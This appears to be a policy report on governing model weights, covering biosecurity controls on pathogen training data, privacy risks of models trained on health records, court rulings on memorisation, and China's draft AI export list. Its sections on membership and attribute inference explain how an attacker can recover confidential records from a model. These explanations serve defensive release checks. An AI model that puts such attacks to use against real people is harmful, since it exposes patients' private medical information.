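| Evo 2 (DNA) | Arc Institute and partners | About 2.2 × 10^24 | About a forty-fifth |

The 10^23-operation reporting threshold in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred models and found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the threshold by a factor of six. But its developers were Chinese and had finished training it in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The compute used for biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors would soon have crossed the threshold had the order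 stayed in force.

Epoch AI also found that the word "primarily" leaves a gap in the reporting requirement. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically trains on around 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without having to report anything, because biology would still be a minority of the data and the total compute would be below 10^26.

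A more basic problem is that compute reveals little about which biology a model has learned. Viral proteins make up about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large public database. Leaving them out would barely change the compute needed to train on the database, but could remove much of what a model learns about viruses. GovAI considers it an open question how well compute predicts the abilities of biological tools.

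Rules for large companies also miss many developers of biological models. Universities and research institutes build a good share of them, and Epoch AI found that the vast majority in its dataset had freely downloadable code and weights. California's revenue condition and the EU's restriction to general-purpose models would probably exclude most of these models.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

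Evo 2 is the best-known attempt to make a biological model safer through its data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, built it with NVIDIA and researchers from three universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model learned from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. Training took several months on over 2,000 H100 chips. The team then released the weights, the code and the training data.

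The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute cites potential ethics and safety risks. The exclusion covers much more than human viruses, which makes some sense because animal viruses sometimes cross into people, and with a broad rule, developers don't have to guess which ones will.

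The omission worked as intended in the released model. Evo 2 did poorly on the excluded kinds of virus, at some tasks no better than chance, according to ScienceBlog's account of the developers' paper. When testers tried to generate viral proteins with it, the results were "effectively random". It still did well at other tasks, such as predicting with over 90% accuracy which mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 are harmful. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins and also saw performance on virus tasks fall. Chan and colleagues report that later studies found that leaving data out does not reliably keep a capability out of an openly released model.

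The omission also hinders virologists, who might have used the model to study vaccines or track mutations. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, written by the developers of the virology model LucaVirus, reports that technical and biosafety challenges have limited the use of the Evo and ESM models in the field. Their project also shows that one developer's restraint does little to constrain others.

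Evo 2's developers had to decide for themselves what was too risky. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is "no expert-backed guidance" on which data are dangerous, so developers make their best guess. Pannu also pointed out that voluntarily leaving data out achieves less while the same data are freely available to everyone else.

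### Biosecurity data levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes a common standard that would restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a call to keep AI from being used for bioweapons, which included data access controls but not this particular scheme.

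A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). Each level depends on what an AI model could probably learn from the data. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
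| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how they spread or resist treatment | Users whose project has approval |
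| BDL-4 | Traits of altered viruses more dangerous than the natural ones, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance |

Raw sequences sit near the bottom of this scale. The upper levels mostly contain functional data, which are measurements of what a virus or one of its proteins does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume models learn more from these data, because cells and bodies are so complex that a virus's behaviour is hard to work out from its genome alone. They admit some models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data. If larger models generalise well from sequences, the levels would need revision.

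The proposal covers only data that scientists have yet to produce. It would leave existing public databases as they are, including the genomes that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data. Any benefit would therefore grow slowly, as new experiments produced better data than the old ones.

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to run the system. The Board would write rules specific enough to apply without much judgment, naming the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong in each level. A lead scientist would classify an experiment before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would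 bind companies as well as researchers with public grants.

Bloomfield and colleagues do not want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to run this permanently, because a funder may be too close to the scientists it supports. They would accept NIH rules as a stopgap if Congress were slow to act.

### How a model would inherit its status

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where users run their code on the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. The operator would bar users from exporting the raw weights of models trained there on high-hazard data. This rule would treat the weights as sensitive because of their training data, regardless of the model's size or test scores.

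Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how changes in a human virus affect its resistance to a drug. The data would probably belong in BDL-3. Another team could train a model on the data inside the secure environment and take out results such as a list of existing drugs that are likely to keep working. The team could not remove the weights, even if the model were small enough to run on a laptop. A colleague who trained a similar model on data from soil bacteria could publish the weights immediately.

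The rule is less clear for models trained on a mix of restricted and other data. If a developer added a small BDL-3 dataset to the trillions of nucleotides used for a model like Evo 2, a strict reading would restrict the whole model. This gives developers a strong reason to keep restricted data out of general models, which may be the rule's most useful effect. But the Board would have to decide whether any amount of restricted data is enough to restrict a model, and whether a model that passes safety tests may leave the environment. The companion paper allows for evaluations and required safeguards before a model leaves, but it does not assign a status to weights for each data level.

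Secure environments of this kind already work for health records, but they have not hosted large-scale AI training. Training a model like Evo 2 in one would require thousands of data-centre chips. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform because a small laboratory could not afford its own.

### An index of biological AI tools

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, graded finished tools rather than the data that goes into them. The team found about 1,100 tools from 76 countries by searching the scientific literature and asking experts. It narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, then picked 57 to represent a range of tasks and designs in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen traits.

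The team scored each of the 57 tools on its abilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability (roughly, how ready it is and how easily someone can get it). The team then combined the scores into one rating. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two groups.

| Rating | Tools | Share | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
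| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| All others | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Eight of the 13 tools in the top group (61.5%) were fully open. That share partly reflects the rating method, which counts availability and so helps push open tools to the top. Chan and colleagues found no correlation in the index between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

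The 23% figure applies to tools chosen because they were advanced, so it does not mean that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. Outsiders also cannot easily check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues object in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed or show which countries' rules cover them. Publishing the names would help developers and regulators, but it would also help people looking for the most dangerous tools to find them.

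RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings current. It plans to publish summaries, share the details only with trusted governments, and offer developers a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools. Zakaria warns that a tool's risk can change when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI agent that plans and repeats the work, so a rating of the tool alone may soon be out of date.

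### Controlling the data or the weights

The main argument for controlling data is that good functional data require a laboratory, money and trained staff, while code and computing power are easy to get. An experiment on a dangerous virus usually has a funder and a safety committee who know about it before any data exist, whereas a developer can train a model in private. Controlling one dataset also affects every model that might have used it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if the most hazardous data were secure, there would be less reason to worry about publishing weights.

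Controls on weights come too late for many existing tools. At most five of the 13 tools in the index's top group still have anything to withhold. For future tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes giving users different levels of access according to risk. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. A university group would find this harder, because someone would have to host the model and vet its users for years after the grant ran out.

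Data can be harder to contain than weights, however, because the files can be much smaller. Evo 2's 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which would take about 18 hours to copy at 10 megabits a second. A table of 100,000 laboratory measurements at 50 bytes each takes up 5 megabytes and would take four seconds to copy at the same speed. The limits on outgoing traffic that Anthropic uses to protect its weights would not stop a file small enough to email. This is a good reason to keep the top levels of data inside secure environments instead of sending copies to approved scientists.

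Many scientists object to restrictions on pathogen data because they need the data to protect people. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that they would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised an outbreak, but early warning depends on scientists comparing new genomes before then. BDL-1 covers newly sequenced genomes of animal and human viruses. Data released during an emergency also cannot be made secret again afterwards.

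Delay is a more ordinary worry. NIH committees already control access to human genetic data to protect privacy, and they can take months to decide on a request. The proposal guarantees deadlines and appeals in response to that experience. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on AI and bioweapons, would combine tiered access with large public projects that produce more data for curing disease. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can have access controls and still be well organised and easy for machines to use.

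Other experts doubt that withholding pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, similarly suggest that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may contribute to advanced abilities. The results from Evo 2 and ESM3 are evidence that withholding data would help, but they mostly concern prediction, which falls short of designing a pathogen. In *Build biological data access controls*, BlueDot Impact favours the controls but complains that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm that they would delay dangerous abilities.

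Pannu answers that researchers are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, so it is worth guarding against the worst case. The same uncertainty makes it hard to know which data to guard. It seems sensible to restrict new data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 first, where the potential harm is greatest and relatively few scientists need access, and to leave routine genome sequences open until somebody has measured what restricting them would achieve.

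Even with data restrictions, some worrying models will be trained on unrestricted data. For these, Trump and colleagues propose an embargo before release, during which diagnostic laboratories and companies that screen DNA orders could prepare. The embargo would start if tests showed that a model had a worrying ability, and end once specific work, such as updating a screening method, was complete. They consider the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order a poor guide because biological risk assessment can take weeks or months.

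### What governments and funders have adopted

No government or research funder appears to have adopted the biosecurity data levels, and the Pathogen Data Board does not exist. The index has no legal force either. In August 2026 Guerra still described biological data as "freely out there and open".

The nearest US measures are more general. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on large scientific datasets. According to LawAI, its plan for the first datasets and models must include "risk-based cybersecurity measures". This requires the data to be protected but does not grade pathogens by risk. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommends a central US resource with built-in access controls, which Congress would have to authorise. In an April memo, the engineering biology consortium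 EBRC (2026) recommends replacing the current patchwork with a managed-access system that has a single data-use agreement.

The 10^23 reporting threshold was the only rule written specifically for biological models, and it lapsed with the 2023 order. The June 2026 order covers only hacking. For now, a university that trains a model on virus data mostly decides for itself whether to publish the weights.

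## Models trained on confidential or secret data

Biosecurity researchers want to restrict some pathogen data because a model could learn dangerous skills from it. Hospitals and intelligence agencies mostly worry that someone could use a model's weights to recover the confidential records it was trained on.

### How weights give away training data

Ideally, a model's weights capture general patterns in the training data, such as the link between smoking and lung disease. They can also capture individual examples, which researchers call memorisation. A language model may memorise a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training text and reproduce it when a user types the opening words. A model trained on hospital records may memorise a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, because no general pattern covers that case.

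An attacker can learn about a model's training data even if the model never reproduces any of it. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set by checking how confident the model's predictions are on it, since they tend to be more confident on examples the model was trained on.

DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) illustrates the harm with made-up data. Scientists publish a model that predicts whether a cancer drug will work, trained only on cancer patients. An attacker knows a politician's age, weight and smoking habits from the news. The attacker invents some similar patients, trains a copy of the model on half of them, and measures how much more confident the copy is about that half than about the other. If the real model is as confident about the politician as the copy is about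 the patients it was trained on, the politician was probably in the training data and has had cancer.

In a related attack, attribute inference, the attacker infers a missing part of a record. In DARE UK's example, there are 20 possible combinations of a politician's weight and blood pressure. The attacker tries them all, and the model returns 94% confidence for one and 58% for the next best, so the first is probably correct.

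### Safe on average

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients and tests a membership attack on those patients and 1,000 others. The attack gives each person a score, and a higher score means the person is more likely to have been in the training set. For 990 of the training patients, the scores are no better than random. The other ten have rare diseases that the model memorised, and they get the ten highest scores.

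A common measure of such an attack is the chance that it scores a random training patient above a random outsider. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Here the figure is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The model looks safe by this measure. But an attacker who considers only the ten highest scores can correctly conclude that all ten people were in the training set. If the scores were random, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. DARE UK therefore recommends also comparing the highest and lowest scores. In this example, about half of the people with the ten lowest scores were in the training set.

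An attack can also look more dangerous than it is. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of training patients and wrongly flags 20% of outsiders, and the training set contains one person in every hundred in the region. The chance that a flagged person was really in the training set is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4%

because the few training patients are lost among the many outsiders. The same effect gives some protection to the ten exposed patients. If one outsider in 10,000 scored as high as they did, a region of 100,000 people would contain about ten such outsiders, and the attacker would be right only half the time. A test on 1,000 outsiders is too small to detect an error rate that low.

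### Whether a model may leave a British health-data environment

British researchers usually analyse health records inside trusted research environments, which are secure systems like those proposed for pathogen data. Staff check every table or graph before it leaves, but nobody can check a file of weights by reading it. Researchers who interviewed 14 British and 6 foreign environments found none with a mature process for checking models. Some of these researchers later worked on the DARE UK-funded GRAIMATTER project, which in 2022 published recommendations on what such a process should include.

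The researchers submit the model in an open file format, together with the training code and their own measure of its performance. Staff then run the model on records they withheld from the researchers. If it performs much worse than the researchers reported, it has probably fitted its training examples too closely. Staff also compare the size of the model file with that of the training data, since some software saves the data inside the model by default. They read the code for signs that someone deliberately hid records in the weights. Finally, they simulate membership and attribute attacks, and check the risk to the most exposed people as well as the average risk.

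Some kinds of model need extra precautions:

| Model type | Why it is riskier | Recommended precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, support vector machines, Gaussian processes | They need some or all of the original records to make predictions | No release in the standard form |
| Deep neural networks | They have enough parameters to memorise records | Training on grouped data, or with differential privacy |
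| Ensembles, which combine several models | Safe parts can make an unsafe whole, and the reverse | Tests of the whole and of each part |
| Generators of synthetic data | They can reproduce real records | Differential privacy before release |

DARE UK illustrates the first row with a support vector machine that predicts whether hospital patients will survive. In this hypothetical case, staff open the model file and find exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records. The researchers cannot delete these copies because the model would stop working without them.

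Differential privacy means adding randomness to training so that no single record changes the result much. Leaving aside a small correction term, it guarantees that

P(model, with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(model, without it)

for every model that training might produce. With ε = 0.1, including your record makes any given result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, it could make it 148 times as likely, so the guarantee means little. DARE UK considers the theory informative only for values below 1, at which models lose a lot of accuracy. Researchers can also break the guarantee by accident. If they generate fifty private models and release the one that best matches the ordinary version, they have let the data influence the choice. DARE UK wants the environment's staff to choose the random seed instead.

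A model's release needs several approvals. Ethics and data governance committees, which should include members of the public, review the project at the start. The data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the records, approves the checks and agrees how much risk is acceptable. Staff run the checks and can refuse release on the controller's behalf. The controller should also be able to recall a released model, though DARE UK admits that this may be impossible if the researchers have published the model.

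A model that fails can still be useful if the environment or a trusted partner hosts it, as AI companies host closed-weight models, and limits who can send it questions and how many they can send.

### Software for the checks

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, free software that automates much of this work. Other tools in the same family check tables, plots and statistical models (*A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs*, 2022).

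One part of SACRO-ML wraps around standard training software and warns researchers about risky settings. A decision tree, for instance, sorts patients into ever smaller groups, and by default a final group may contain only one person. The environment can set a minimum group size, such as five, in a file that researchers cannot edit.

The other part attacks the finished model. Nobody can control what attacks people will invent after release, so the software includes a worst case in which the attacker learns from the true lists of who was and was not in the training set. Real attackers would rarely know this much, so the result is an upper bound on the risk. For attribute inference, the software compares the share of records the attack completes correctly inside and outside the training set. If the attack succeeds for 6% of training patients and 3% of others, the ratio is 2, and anything above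 1 suggests a leak. Some success on outsiders is normal because a useful model has learned real patterns.

These attacks take a lot of computing, often because the tester must train 50 to 100 imitation models. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) offers a first step that takes less computing for models built from decision trees. The riskiest settings were much the same across datasets, so researchers can rule them out before training. Accuracy did not correlate with risk, so safer settings need not produce a worse model. Preen and Smith stress, however, that passing these checks cannot certify a model as safe.

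Statisticians consider it routine for environments that hold confidential data to require an ordinary regression to have at least 10 more records than parameters. Under the same rule, a neural network with a million weights would need at least 1,000,010 records. Most large networks would fail, so a custodian who applied the rule strictly could block nearly all modern AI.

Expertise in checking models remains scarce, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls the work "very much a specialist activity". In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, a successor to the GRAIMATTER recommendations, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) try to limit the burden by matching the checks to the risk. They sort projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a leak, and assign each of 28 recommendations to a particular role, such as researcher or output checker.

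### A health model that stays inside

Foresight, a British model that predicts patients' future health, was trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. Both the model and the data remain inside NHS England's secure environment, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre. This avoids having to decide whether the weights are safe to release. ZME Science quotes Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as saying that it was "very hard with rich health data to give 100 per cent certainty" that nobody could be identified.

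Keeping Foresight's weights in-house did not settle whether the model should have been trained. In June 2025 NHS England paused the project after a committee of family doctors' organisations objected that nobody had told it about the training. The doctors' data had been collected for COVID-19 research, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused in July 2026. A simulated attack cannot resolve such a dispute, because it tests whether a model leaks its training data, not whether the developers had permission to use that data.

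### When weights count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. If weights are personal data, their holder needs a legal basis to store them, people may be able to demand erasure, and the rules on sending personal data abroad apply.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out in Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by a probable guess, must be "insignificant". So must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone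 else is reasonably likely to use, and decide case by case.

Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* connects the first condition to attacks such as membership inference, so the health environments' tests could supply much of the evidence. The hospital model with ten exposed patients would probably fail, despite its average of 0.505. Developers also have to keep records, and IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to document how likely extraction is. But the Opinion sets no numerical limit for "insignificant", so two regulators could disagree about the same results.

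Five months earlier, the Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had taken a much simpler position. It concluded that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because "no personal data is stored in LLMs" (quoted in poklaszlo's *Do large language models store personal data?*, 2024). The regulator argued that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position* explains that people could still request information, correction or deletion, but only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

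Hamburg's view is practical, because nobody can find the weights that correspond to one person and delete them. It also fits most of what a language model learns about ordinary people, which is too diluted to recover, but it fits memorised passages badly. If a short prompt reliably produces someone's address, it makes little difference that the address is spread over billions of numbers, since a compressed or encrypted file can't be read directly either but still contains its data. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the key to identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application.

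The EU's highest court has since moved closer to VISCHER's approach in a case that did not involve AI. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), it held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder can realistically identify the people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. Under this reasoning, the same file of weights could be personal data for the hospital that holds the matching records and anonymous for a company abroad that doesn't. The company could not rely much on this reasoning if it published the weights, because anyone with the right background knowledge could then try an attack.

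### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

Courts have come closest to deciding what weights contain in copyright cases. Two rulings in November 2025, a week apart, came out differently.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. OpenAI answered that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store particular texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

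On November 11 the court ruled for GEMA. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two acts of copying, first when the model memorised the lyrics and again when it output them to a user. An exception in copyright law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that it covers preparing the training data and not the training itself. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Because the court thought the models contained the lyrics, the order seems to restrict where OpenAI may keep the weights.

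The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training after accepting that there was no evidence it took place in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that the court still had to decide whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. On November 4 the High Court ruled that it had not. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), the judge wrote that training on the photographs had changed the weights, but that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns.

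The Getty and GEMA rulings conflict less than they appear to. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The London judge therefore did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's. Hogan Lovells lists both cases as under appeal.

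Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the Munich court for stretching the meaning of "reproduction" to cover an accidental effect of training. That objection is somewhat persuasive for copyright, where the law tries to balance the interests of authors and people who build on their work. It would matter less to a patient, who is harmed by a leak whether or not anyone intended the model to memorise the record.

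Both rulings affect people who publish weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who downloads a model with memorised lyrics makes another copy of those lyrics. The London court treated downloads of the weights in the UK as imports, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. If a claimant proves that another model does store copies, publishing its weights for British users could be unlawful.

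### Models trained on state secrets

US government secrets follow a stricter rule, which requires no evidence that anything can be extracted. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, certain officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Anyone who later incorporates, paraphrases or restates that information, or generates it in a new form, must carry over the marking, a practice called derivative classification. A report based on one Secret and one Top Secret source is therefore Top Secret, and it takes the later of the two sources' declassification dates.

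The order does not mention weights, but it covers information regardless of its physical form. Training a model on a secret document could well count as generating the document's contents in a new form. A lawyer could use the London court's reasoning to argue that weights contain only patterns, but an agency is unlikely to rely on that argument because it cannot prove that nobody will ever recover the secret from them.

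An analyst must mark each paragraph of a classified report separately, so that a colleague can remove the Top Secret ones and share the rest. Weights are harder to handle because they can't be divided this way. If an agency fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on a single Top Secret report, the whole file of weights presumably becomes Top Secret, although nearly everything in it came from public text. Engineers can reduce the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing the changes in a small separate file, so that only that file needs the marking. They can also avoid the problem by letting the model look up secret documents when it answers a question, instead of training it on them.

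The Pentagon had used only this second method until 2026. In March of that year, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could then become embedded in the models, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* notes that the military versions would be separate from the companies' ordinary models.

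The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a security clearance for access. Ownership of the data does not settle who owns the resulting weights, which would combine a company's commercial product with classified government data. Derivative classification would at least prevent the company from moving the weights to its own systems.

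A person with a clearance must also need a secret for their work before they may see it. An officer who studies one country's navy may not read the names of informants in another country. If a model were trained on both sets of files, it might reveal the informants to that officer, and a classification marking would not prevent this. The agency would have to train separate models for separate groups of users, or limit each model to data that all its users may see.

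Derivative classification also misses secrets that a model works out from public material. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new and damaging, but an official must first notice that they do. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information about nuclear weapon design is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, though whether this applies to private citizens has been disputed for decades. Such a rule depends on the content of the information, so it would cover a model that learned weapon design from textbooks.

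### Data provenance as a criterion

Falling training costs undermine compute thresholds but don't affect a criterion based on the provenance of the training data. The data's custodian also knows before training starts whether the weights will count as sensitive, and can make access to the data conditional on how the weights are handled, which gives an institution more control at that stage than any other criterion does.

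The restriction may become more justified over time. Preen and Smith cite research in which neural networks with more parameters generally performed better but protected privacy less. Attacks also improve, so a model that passed every test in 2026 may leak training data in 2030. A custodian who releases the weights after a successful test risks a later attack succeeding. Keeping the weights and answering queries instead lets the custodian respond to new attacks.

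The source of a model's training data indicates very little about what the model can do. A model trained on confidential staff rotas may only be able to predict how many nurses a hospital ward needs, while one trained entirely on public code may be able to break into the hospital's network. An institution that judged weights only by the source of their training data would restrict the staffing model and publish the one that could attack the network. The proposed biosecurity data levels partly avoid this problem by grading data according to what a model could learn from them. China's 2026 draft export list has its own categories of "core" and "important" data.

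It is also easy to lose track of which data a model derives from. Suppose a hospital trains a model inside its secure environment and uses it to generate a million synthetic patients. A company trains a second model on those, and a third on the second model's answers. The company can truthfully state that no real patient's record went into the third model, but that model may still contain some of what the first one memorised. DARE UK recommends treating synthetic data as personal data, and Preen and Smith warn that distillation may stop only some attacks. However, restricting every model descended from the first would soon cover models with no recoverable trace of any patient, much as counting a parent model's compute would have brought a customer-service bot under US export control.

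Membership inference, which tests whether particular records were in a model's training data, could help a data custodian investigate somebody else's model. A hospital that suspected a company of training on its records could test whether the company's model was unusually confident about its patients. A strong result across thousands of records would be good evidence, even if the test was unreliable for any single patient. A negative result would prove little, since the model might have learned from the records without memorising them.

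For health data, it is probably most sensible for staff to choose which models to examine based on where the training data came from, and which to release based on the results of the simulated attacks. That way, harmless models aren't held permanently because of their data's origin. This approach suits state secrets less well. A health institution can tolerate a small, measured chance that an attacker learns something about a patient, but an agency protecting an informant's name may accept no risk at all, in which case its weights will stay where it trained them.

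## China's 2026 draft export list

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft export list as Announcement No. 48. The draft would judge weights by training compute, parameter count, the model's global rank, the source of its training data and, for AI agents, end use. Hospitals and intelligence agencies also judge weights by the source of the training data.

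### The catalogue and the draft

China has kept a catalogue of sensitive technologies since 2001. Companies may not export technologies it lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. In 2020, for example, the government restricted algorithms that personalise recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue covers designs and know-how, so a company may need a licence to export the design of a chip but not the chip itself.

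The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar manufacturing, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be added to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one. The draft would prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but would only restrict technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders need it too.

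The public could comment until November 15. The new prohibitions and licence requirements will apply only once a revised catalogue takes effect.

### The registration duty

A temporary duty to register exports began on October 16 and lasts until then. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16.

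Read literally, the duty to register exports covers everything in the annex, including technologies listed as prohibited. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company only has to register the export of a prohibited technology, unless another law forbids it. The ministry would at least learn of the plan in time to intervene. But companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the ministry may not hear about an export if the company wrongly decides that its technology isn't listed.

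The first reported registrations came within a week. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, have registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. It does not name the models. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

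The duty does not seem to have slowed publication much. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by October 22. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Core data and important data

Two of the proposed tests for large models concern training data. Companies could not export a model trained on "core data", and they would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". Both terms come from existing Chinese law.

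The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Under regulations in force since January 2025, data count as important if tampering, leaks or illegal use could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. The data must also concern a particular field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale.

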